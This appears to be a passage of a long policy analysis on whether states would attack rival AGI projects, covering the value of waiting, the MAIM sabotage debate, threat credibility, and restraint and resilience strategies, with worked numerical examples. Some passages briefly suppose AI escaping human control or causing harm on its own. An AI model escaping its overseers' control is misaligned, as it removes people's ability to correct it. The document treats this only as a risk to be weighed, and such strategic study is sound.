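If he would lose 4 by going to war, he does best by waiting. There is a one-in-five chance that he will have to attack later, and he would then lose 4 from the war and an expected 10 from the chance that the attack fails. His expected loss from waiting is therefore a fifth of 14, or 2.8. That is 3.2 less than if he attacked now, because waiting gives him an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss of 4 from war. Even if the rival uses the time to protect its project, waiting is still better unless the later attack's chance of success falls below 0.48.

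If war would cause a loss of 15, the leader would rather never attack than attack now. But if he learned that the project was decisive, he would order an attack, because it would avert an expected loss of 40 and cause a loss of only 15. The new information would change his decision without any change in his values or courage.

A leader's unwillingness to attack today therefore doesn't prove that he would be unwilling later. His rival could easily watch him tolerate one model after another and wrongly conclude that he would tolerate anything. Events can also change a leader's priorities quickly. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that George W. Bush had planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001.

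Real signs are rarely so clear. A warning might appear for 80 per cent of decisive projects but also for 25 per cent of harmless ones. A leader who saw it should raise p from 0.2 to about 0.44. That is above the 0.375 at which he would fight even the more damaging war, so he would attack even though the project was still more likely harmless than decisive.

### When the sign comes too late

The main argument against waiting is that the sign leaders are waiting for may come too late. Mazarr's critique of MAIM quotes the view of MAIM's proposers that a state would act rather than wait for a rival to turn superintelligence into a weapon. IAPS thinks a rival could use its lead to hinder other countries' AI research. If that had already happened, a leader who had planned a cyberattack might find his best hackers far behind.

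Leaders would also have less time than they expected. A leader who expected a year between the sign and a decisive advantage would have about five weeks if AI then sped up progress tenfold. Intelligence analysts would have to notice the change, persuade their superiors and find the right targets in that time.

Such an acceleration may have limits. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in a 2026 paper that the time needed to train each new generation of AI cannot shrink to nothing, according to a summary in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark. Some improvements, such as better software around a model, might take seconds to test, but replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. A leader could wait longer if a decisive advantage required new chips than if it required only better algorithms. Ord also thinks that even a tenfold acceleration would be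 dangerous.

Experts could recognise the sign and still disagree about what it meant. Employees of the leading AI companies have told the US government that their companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the claim and found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI development. A president who learned that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research would not know whether he had weeks or years to respond.

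In the example with the milder war, if the project really is decisive, the leader should wait only if he has at least a 56 per cent chance of seeing the sign in time. In the example with the more severe war, he should not attack now, however unlikely he is to see the sign in time, because never attacking is better than attacking now. The risk of seeing the sign too late is therefore a reason to attack now only for a leader who already prefers attacking now to never attacking.

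Protecting a project can also make an early attack more tempting. Suppose the rival starts moving its chips into bunkers, and the leader expects this to cut a later attack's chance of success to 0.3. In the milder war, his expected loss would be 7.8 if he waits and 6 if he attacks now. An attack becomes less attractive once the bunkers are finished, so he has a limited time to act while they are being built.

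### Power shifts that a leader cannot see

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in relations between rising and declining states. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly what is happening. Suppose a country could expect to win 60 per cent of whatever was in dispute if it fought today, but only 30 per cent after its rival's rise, and the war would destroy 10 per cent. The rival could promise to go on treating the country as generously as it does now, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. The country stands to lose 30 per cent of what is in dispute by waiting, more than the war would destroy, so it may fight.

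If the rival has only a one-in-five chance of rising, the country expects to lose 6 by waiting, which is less than 10. It therefore has a reason to keep the peace for now, but that reason would disappear if it became sure the shift was coming.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. If rivals could see these investments, a state would know that starting one meant war, and wouldn't start. If it could hide them, it might try to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon programme exists. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't building the weapon, because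 the threat of war has already deterred many of the states that would have built it.

An AGI project only partly fits this theory, because companies build AI mostly to make money. A government might give up a secret weapons programme to avoid a war, but giving up its whole AI industry would be much harder. Even if each country could see everything the other was doing, the threat of an attack might not stop the project, and the two countries could end up in the situation Powell describes.

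Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that gets imperfect information over time about a rival's nuclear efforts and progress. The state tolerates a young programme, and considers attacking or making a deal only when it estimates that the rival is close to a bomb. This is roughly how the leader in the example behaves. Because the estimate may be wrong, the state can attack a programme that has stalled or miss one that is about to succeed.

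Their earlier article, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), also covers the period before either side has a new weapon, as is the case for the United States and China with AGI. War during that period is more likely if one side has a much better chance of getting the weapon first, and if both expect a war once somebody has it. On this account, a close race is safer than a lopsided one, because a country that thinks it may win the race has less reason to fight beforehand.

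### Is the ambiguous period the most dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks uncertainty makes war more likely. In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger comes in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. States can't tell what their rivals can do or will tolerate, so they assume the worst and may strike early rather than face a stronger enemy later. She points to the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She would prefer to get through this period quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress.

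This is closer to the theory of option value than it seems. Waiting is valuable only if the leader learns something from it. In the situation Kreps fears, the leader learns very little and becomes more frightened over time. She assumes that governments could see some test results and roughly how much computing power a rival was using. If they could, a leader would have a good reason to wait even during the ambiguous period.

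Her history is also less alarming than it looks. None of those crises led either superpower to attack the other's nuclear programme. The most dangerous one, over Cuba, began when American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles, so the United States was reacting to clear evidence.

How long the uncertainty lasts also matters. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to being right, leaders will face a shorter period of uncertainty but will also have less time to learn. He expects companies in a hurry to cut corners on safety and security.

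### The "suicide region"

Dixit and Pindyck showed that the more damaging a mistake would be, the more there is to gain by waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model to show that waiting can lose all its value when two countries are racing to deploy AGI and a disaster would hit both equally.

Suppose AGI is worth 60 to the country that deploys it first, if it stays under control, and nothing to the other country. Deploying it costs 10. There is a 50 per cent chance that the AI escapes control, in which case each country loses 100. The country that deploys first expects to gain 30 from the AGI, lose 50 from the possible disaster and spend 10 on deployment, for a net loss of 30. The other country expects to lose 50, because it faces the same risk and gains nothing. Each would rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be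 better off if neither deployed.

A worse disaster doesn't make countries wait. If each country would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the first to deploy expects to lose 480 and the other 500. Going first is still better by 20, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same for both. Tan calls the range of values in which countries deploy AGI despite expecting to lose by it the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 20 to 120 when the loss from the disaster is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when the loss is 1,000.

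The result depends on some strong assumptions, most importantly that if one country holds back, the other will certainly go ahead. If there is some chance that it won't, the harm from the disaster no longer cancels out, and a worse disaster makes countries more careful, as common sense suggests. If the disaster does 100 units of harm, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 60 per cent. At 1,000 units, that threshold rises to 96 per cent.

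Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each country should expect the other to accelerate. He contrasts this with the earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can last if the expected harm from an accident exceeds the advantage of going first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies* also finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Which model applies depends largely on what each leader believes the other will do, and there is little evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI.

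Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the second country could count on a share of the benefits, it would have less reason to hurry. In the example where the harm from a disaster is set at 100, it would need about 45 per cent for the countries to wait as long as they should, counting the harm to both, and no government has offered its rival a share close to that.

The result doesn't apply directly to an attack. Tan models the decision to deploy AGI, and he notes that a nuclear first strike works differently. A country that doesn't start a nuclear war can hope to avoid one, so the loss from the war doesn't cancel out. In his formula, with the same numbers, the gain needed to justify a first strike rises from 120 to 1,020 as the loss from failure rises from 100 to 1,000. He doesn't estimate the value of the option to wait, which he leaves for later research.

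The model still matters indirectly to a leader considering an attack. If he believes his rival is in the suicide region, he should expect it to deploy AGI early and carelessly, which would give him less time to wait and more reason to fear an accident. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, and might speed it up if each side thought its own AI was safer. But a disaster at a rival's laboratory could convince a leader who had been waiting to attack that he should wait no longer.

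### Treating 1 per cent as certain

Some leaders don't wait for a threat to become likely before they act. In late 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

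In the rule for attacking, this means acting as if p were 1 when it is really 0.01. With the other numbers unchanged, an attack averts an expected loss of 0.4 at the real odds and 40 at Cheney's. At the real odds, a leader could justify even the milder war only if L were above 1,000, or ten times as bad as a nuclear war. People who fear extinction or permanent tyranny may think some losses are that bad. But anyone who gives so much weight to a small chance of disaster has to do the same for the disasters that an attack might cause, such as a nuclear war or a rival that rebuilds its AI in a hurry with fewer safeguards.

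The American response in Pakistan was much milder than Cheney's words. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and Bush sent the CIA director to Islamabad to press its president for help. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. That war had other causes, and Cheney was not the president. Still, the two cases suggest that a leader may accept very weak evidence when an attack seems to carry little risk for his country and stay careful when the risk seems high. An attack on Chinese or American AI would seem risky unless he thought he could keep it secret.

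### Keeping options open

Some strategists think governments should spend money now so that they can afford to decide later. A RAND strategy published in 2026 recommends what it calls "Freedom of Action", because nobody knows which policy will turn out to be best. According to Clark, it lists five main uncertainties:

- How close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits.
- Whether people and advanced AI can coexist.
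- Whether countries can agree to restrain AI development.
- Whether one country can gain a decisive advantage.
- Whether technology controls can stop a domestic or foreign AI programme.

The last two are close to p and s in the rule for attacking. RAND wants the United States to learn more about all five by, for example, monitoring the most advanced AI at home and abroad and developing ways to verify agreements. It also wants crisis plans and more safety research. "Deterrence", one of the seven broad strategies it considers, would use every tool of national power to prevent foreign programmes and, if necessary, destroy them. The United States would also have to halt its own most advanced AI development, a much greater sacrifice than Washington has been willing to make.

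Frelinger and Mueller similarly want to give decision-makers as many long-term options as possible, whatever path AI takes. The example gives an idea of what this might be worth. In the more destructive war, a leader who can wait for a clear sign expects to lose 5, compared with 10 if he never attacks. He should therefore be willing to spend up to 5, a twentieth of the loss from a nuclear war, on the satellites, spies and experts who would spot the sign. The United States spends far less than that. Clark, whose own company is developing AI, compares the current US approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts or brakes.

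Preparing for a later decision can frighten the other side. The satellites that could verify an agreement on data centres could also help a government target the centres. A Chinese official who saw the United States mapping his country's data centres might reasonably think an attack was coming and speed up efforts to hide them.

Governments also have to decide in advance how they would respond to a warning. A research agenda on slowing AI, which Clark describes in the same newsletter, includes questions about who would watch for signs of danger, who would have authority to act on them, and how much error they should accept for the sake of speed. If a president's advisers are still arguing about these questions when a sign appears, the president may wait because nobody has made a decision.

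### Blame and credit

Leaders also wait for political reasons. With p at 0.2 and u at 0.5, there is a nine-in-ten chance that an attack would prevent nothing, because the rival would never have done the feared harm. Even if the attack did prevent a disaster, nobody could prove it. Everyone would see the dead soldiers and the ruined economy, but the averted disaster would be described only in intelligence reports.

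In the early 1960s Henry Kissinger called this dilemma the problem of conjecture. A leader who acts early can never show that he needed to, and if he waits, he may be lucky. His example was Hitler in 1936, when Britain and France could have stopped him fairly easily but could not yet be sure what he wanted. If they had fought, many historians might now be criticising them for starting an unnecessary war.

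An American president can also leave the problem to his successor. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, so he is more likely to face the results of his own delay. But a limited term can also push a leader to act sooner, as it seems to have done when Begin ordered the Osirak raid shortly before an election.

After a disaster, people blame leaders for having waited. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks asked at length why the government had missed the warnings. A president who had tolerated a Chinese AI project, and then saw it cripple American power stations, would face the same questions from Congress. He might then accept much weaker evidence as grounds for an attack than he would have a week earlier.

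## How likely is an attack, and would a threat of one be believed?

A planned war to stop a rival's AGI project is unlikely for now, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to believe a threat to start one. Both judgements depend on leaders' doubts about AGI, so they could change quickly if those doubts faded. Covert sabotage is more likely than war because leaders would risk much less by trying it.

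Experts disagree widely on the odds of war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. No country has ever gone to war over AGI, so counting past cases can't settle the disagreement.

### What makes an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash, whose working paper RAND published in 2025, set aside the technical question of whether AGI is coming. They asked what would follow politically if progress towards it continued, drew up a list of things that push states towards preventive war, and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the list, which has four variables:

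- The shift in power that a leader expects, including how fast it will come and how long it will last.
- How well the available ways of stopping it would work.
- What they would cost.
- Whether he thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as demands he could not accept.

The rule for attacking already covers most of this, but a leader who expects war anyway will also think he loses less by fighting now. In the earlier example, attacking averted an expected loss of 8, which did not justify losing 15 in a war. Suppose he also sees a 60 per cent chance of an equally damaging war with the same rival later, perhaps over Taiwan, and thinks that attacking now would prevent it. Fighting now then adds only 6 to his expected losses from war, which is less than the 8 it averts, so he attacks.

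Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Before risking war, a leader would have to believe four things: that AGI was about to shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that this would leave him at the mercy of enemies who wanted to destroy his country, that force could prevent it, and that he could use force without starting a general war that destroyed his country anyway. If the chance of his holding each belief were 40 per cent, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of his holding all four would be less than 3 per cent.

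However, beliefs like these tend to occur together. Someone convinced that a rival's AI could rule the world may also start to think the worst of the rival. If a leader who held the first belief had a 70 per cent chance of holding each of the others, the figure would rise to about 14 per cent.

Strong belief in AGI therefore raises the risk of an attack. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If leaders instead expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armies, the country that is behind can hope to catch up without attacking.

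### Fighting to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which need not amount to war.

A leader who already has AGI knows that it is possible and what it can do. His AI may also have given him better cyberweapons and defences, which would make an attack more likely to work and a war less harmful to him. But he has less to lose, because a rival that catches up would become his equal rather than dominate him. Suppose he thinks the rival has a 90 per cent chance of catching up, that losing his monopoly would do him 20 units of harm whatever the rival intended, and that an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working. Attacking would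 avert an expected 14.4 units of harm, so he holds back if he expects the war to do 15. If he thinks his new defences have cut that to 10, he attacks. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests that he would be wrong about the defences, but he might not learn this until after he had attacked.

The nearest historical case is more reassuring, because the United States did not go to war to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But in the late 1940s the country had fairly few bombs and could not have been sure of winning quickly. A president who thought AGI had made victory easy would have less reason to hold back than Truman did.

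If Burdette and Demelash are right, the United States may be the likelier attacker, because it is ahead. The usual case for MAIM starts from the opposite fear, that the country falling behind will attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Its developers found that governments which saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. But people who play a game about transformative AI probably already believe it is possible, and no lives depend on their decisions. Similarly, in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, the players who urged a more aggressive response were those who already believed in a first-mover advantage.

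### Does believing in AGI have to lead to war?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally. It uses game theory to argue that these assumptions, which many people cite as reasons for the United States to race, make a race self-defeating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the paper concludes that such a race would be even more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear arms race. It would raise the risk of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy.

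They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each country gains 5 if both hold back and loses 5 if both race. If one races alone, it gains only 3, because victory comes with a high risk of war or disaster, and the other loses 10. A country should then hold back if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that its rival will do the same.

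The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies* is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides choose sabotage. It differs from Katzke and Futerman's model mostly in how bad it assumes winning would be. Leaders will think they are in RAND's game if they see only the benefits of winning, and in Katzke and Futerman's if they also see the dangers. There is little sign that American or Chinese leaders see either the benefits or the dangers as clearly as Katzke and Futerman assume, so the pair's warning applies best to a future in which someone has convinced those leaders of both.

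### How a war could start anyway

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) doubt that nuclear-armed states would fight a preventive war over something as unfamiliar and harmless-looking as training an AI. They add that eliminating a rival's AI programme might be impossible, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough.

These doubts are weakest where they assume that leaders don't see the danger. If a rival's AIs were obviously improving themselves very quickly, training would no longer look harmless, and a leader might risk even nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba.

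They also describe how AI could lead to war without anybody planning to attack an AGI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. In such a crisis, both sides could go to war expecting to win. Each might misjudge the other's strength, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and might not know that hackers had already got into its own military networks.

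Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that either side in a war over Taiwan might attack the other's AI industry. The attacker might do so to weaken its enemy's economy or put pressure on its government, even if it did not believe in AGI. Data centres are therefore in more danger than the low odds of a war over AGI suggest.

Attacks are more likely still when the attacker has little to lose. Mueller points out that a low chance of success does little to deter an attack if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Suppose a leader thinks a piece of malware has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping the rival's project. With the other numbers from the earlier example, using it averts an expected loss of 0.5. He would not start a war for that, but he might well approve the malware if he thought the expected loss from being caught was 0.1. Theft is another such option. A defender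 of MAIM, commenting on a critical article by Wildeford and Delaney, argued that stealing a model also counts as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the rival's lead.

American strategists have not settled what the United States would do. In August 2026 CNAS urged officials to play through a scenario in which they must decide when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. It also urged the government to prepare to steal the technology if China developed AGI first, which would be a much safer response than bombing.

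### Why critics think the threat is empty

Even a leader who would never start a war over AI might hope to stop a rival by threatening one. The best-known plan for doing so is the MAIM strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, which predicts that states would sabotage each other's AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a state would do this only if it knew a rival was about to dominate it and preferred the risk of war to being dominated. They think one or both of these conditions may not hold.

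Governments currently treat training an AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. A leader would have to reverse that view, and be very confident that AI was a winner-takes-all weapon, before attacking. The leader would also have no obvious moment to attack. Everyone knows when a nuclear attack has begun, but AI improves in small steps, each of which may seem too small to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney borrow the term "salami slicing" for this.

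The attacker would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and an American president who expected this would ignore their threats to attack.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by three RAND researchers, had made similar objections, which Mazarr restates in his later essay. The objections are that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war. Mazarr also warns that both sides would watch each other so nervously that they could end up in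 a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A threat too weak to stop a rival's project can therefore still cause a war by mistake.

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a rival might ignore the threat even if he believed it. He loses his project whether he stops it himself or an attack destroys it, so the threat can deter him only if the attack would do extra damage. Suppose the project is worth 10 to him. If he is 90 per cent sure that an attack will come and succeed, extra damage of a little over 1 is enough to make him stop. If he is 50 per cent sure, the extra damage has to exceed 10, and if he is 20 per cent sure, 40. A threat he doubts therefore has to be far more destructive to deter him, but more destructive threats are usually harder to believe.

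### "Norms will adapt"

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that attitudes change when strategic facts change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They expect that once national security experts understand superintelligence, governments will see a bid to build it as an act of aggression and accept sabotage as self-defence.

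They also think critics underestimate how ready states already are. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt it. Neither group has to believe in superintelligence to do its job. This is a good argument that the means of sabotage will exist, but weaker evidence that a president would use them. He would have to decide whether to risk retaliation, and he may never have thought about superintelligence.

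Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the lack of an obvious line by proposing one. States could threaten sabotage if a rival let a huge fleet of AIs design the next generation without human help. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, which would give other states time to act. They also argue that vague threats can work, since American generals have hinted that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

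That example supports the critics' case at least as much. If a vague nuclear threat protects the American grid from Chinese hackers, it may also protect the American data centres that run on it. The grid's survival is weak evidence that the threat works, because China may not have wanted to attack it in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can change how a rival builds its AI even if the rival is determined to carry on. It might avoid the methods most likely to provoke sabotage, or spend money on protection that would otherwise have gone to research. If it refused all talks and moved everything into bunkers, other states would at least know what it intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence could slow the most advanced projects, but find it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently.

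Both sides could be right, because Wildeford and Delaney describe leaders as they are now, while Hendrycks and Khoja describe leaders who have learned what AI can do. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which also argues for MAIM, predicts that it will become the normal state of affairs "as nations wake up to this possibility". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would openly allow its members to use limited force against states building superintelligence, and similarly predicts that leaders will be willing to do so once they understand the danger. These predictions may be right, but they don't help a leader who has to threaten an attack before other leaders understand the danger.

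### When would a weak threat become strong?

A Chinese leader would have trouble believing an American threat, because the president making it also talks about products and riches, and the US government allows advanced chips to go to China. The president would have the same trouble believing a Chinese threat, since Beijing has left many of those chips unbought.

Expensive actions would do more than speeches to make a threat believable. Suppose Xi thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the American president would attack a Chinese project that seemed likely to yield a decisive advantage. The president then bans all AI chip sales to China and sends soldiers to guard American laboratories. If Xi thinks a president who would attack has an 80 per cent chance of taking these steps, and one who would not has a 20 per cent chance, he should raise his estimate to about 31 per cent. He would take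 the next threat more seriously but still think it was probably a bluff.

New evidence about the technology could have a larger effect, because it could change what the president believes as well as what Xi thinks the president believes. A leader who tolerates a project today may be willing to attack it once he knows what it can do. For example, a laboratory might show that its AIs had designed a much better successor in weeks without human help, or an AI might find most of a country's submarines in a naval exercise. Either result would make it harder for a leader to call AI a commercial contest, and harder for his rival to assume that he still saw it as one.

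For a threat to be believed, both leaders would have to see the evidence behind it. In October 1962 Kennedy's ambassador showed photographs of the Cuban missile sites at the United Nations, so the Soviet government could see the evidence the Americans had. If a president learned from a spy that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research, he might be ready to attack while China's leaders still thought he was bluffing. He could publish the evidence, but that might expose the spy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proposers admit. IAPS thinks that China would probably notice a takeoff that lasted months or years, but that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might take it by surprise.

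The first alarming evidence about AI may also not be about a rival's progress. Mazarr expects a series of frightening events, such as someone using AI to design a lethal pathogen or a model causing harm on its own. These would convince leaders that AI is dangerous, but not that a rival was about to dominate them. After a terrorist attack that used AI, a president would have more reason to ask Beijing for help than to threaten it. Mazarr thinks AI's steady, uneven progress will be visible enough to calm leaders, though he accepts that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change this.

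### What should advisers tell a leader?

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Convincing a leader that AGI could transform the balance of power makes the leader more likely to consider an attack, but saying little may leave the leader unprepared when AGI arrives. Clark thinks the findings of Burdette and Demelash make it less obvious than most people would assume that advisers should tell leaders.

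Convincing a leader that AGI is decisive makes his threats more credible, but it also makes him more willing to carry them out, so it can raise the chance of war. Suppose that a rival would heed a sceptical leader's threat and stop its project 10 per cent of the time, and that the leader would attack 1 per cent of the time if the rival ignored him. The chance of war is then 0.9 per cent. Now suppose that his advisers convince him, and that the rival heeds him 60 per cent of the time but he attacks 30 per cent of the time if ignored. The chance of war rises to 12 per cent. The rival would have to heed the convinced leader more than 97 per cent of the time for war to be less likely than before.

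Keeping a leader uninformed is also dangerous. A leader who first heard about automated AI research when a rival achieved it would have to decide in a hurry, perhaps on the advice of whoever was most frightened. He would also have had no reason to protect his own laboratories or set up talks while there was time. And advisers cannot keep a president ignorant for long when company heads discuss superintelligence with him at dinner.

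Advisers who tell a leader how powerful AGI might be can also tell him that experts disagree about whether it could overcome nuclear weapons, that an attack might not stop the project, and that his own country could lose control of its AI. Under the rule, a leader who raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers s from 0.8 to 0.6 expects an attack to avert a loss of 12, which is more than the 8 in the original example but still not enough to justify the more damaging war. A balanced briefing is therefore safer than an alarming one, although it may still leave him more willing to fight than before.

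### Promising not to use it

Another way to make war less likely is to give the rival less to fear. In Patell and Guest's version of this, which they call "restraint", the United States would decide not to threaten its rivals' existence, even if it acquired AI that made overpowering them easy, and would try to convince them of this in advance. They argue that this is in America's own interest, because even a war that the United States won would do it terrible harm. They note that at some points in the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with Moscow stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

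In the earlier example, a rival who puts u at 0.5 would fight the milder war. To avert it, American promises would only have to lower his estimate to just under 0.25. But Patell and Guest see two main obstacles, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger. States often make promises believable by "tying their hands", or arranging to suffer if they break their word. Suppose that breaking the promise would do 5 units of damage to America's reputation, and that dominating China would be worth 50 units to an aggressive president. He would make the promise, wait until he had the AI, and then break it. To stop him, the penalty would have to be larger than the gain, and few penalties would be that large. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving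 a foreign enemy, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish him. Even a huge fine would matter little if AI had made the country very rich.

The type shift problem is that governments change their minds. Suppose China's leaders think that any given president has a 15 per cent chance of wanting to use a decisive advantage against them. If the advantage lasted for three presidencies, and the chances were independent, they would put the chance of at least one such president at 39 per cent. But the promise only has to last until China catches up. If China expected to do that within one presidency, it would face only the 15 per cent risk.

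Patell and Guest therefore look for measures stronger than promises. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, build hardware that keeps AIs from having certain abilities, or change its rules on war powers and on how officials use AI. The strongest measures, which they call "foreclosure guarantees", would make it difficult or impossible to trample a rival. A future government could reverse many of the simpler steps, and some of the stronger ones depend on technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not completely reassure a rival who was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against him. They are more hopeful about a rival with realistic doubts.

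### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which relies on making the United States hard to hurt rather than on others trusting it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce, without racing to win or trying to slow AI down. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, when each side came to accept that it could not disarm the other.

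A rival has less reason to attack a country with a resilient AI industry, because the attack is less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that no single strike could stop the country's AI development. An American president also has less reason to attack if the United States can counter the rival's weapons, because the rival's AGI would be less frightening.

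Protection has drawbacks, though. Mueller notes that a government pays for most of it in advance and may gain little if it leaves an attacker some weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy hardening of AI projects as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became immune to hackers and saboteurs, a state that still wanted to stop one would have only missiles left. Protecting the power grid, hospitals and nuclear forces is less alarming than moving chips into bunkers, because it makes a government safer from a rival's AI without hiding its own. Moving chips into bunkers looks much more like preparation for a bid to dominate.

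Restraint and resilience don't fully address the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash think is relatively more likely, one by a country trying to keep its monopoly on AGI. A US president could keep a promise never to threaten China's existence and still bomb a Chinese data centre so that only the United States had AGI. Mazarr proposes a broader commitment, in which both countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, and a president with a monopoly to protect would have the strongest reason to break one.
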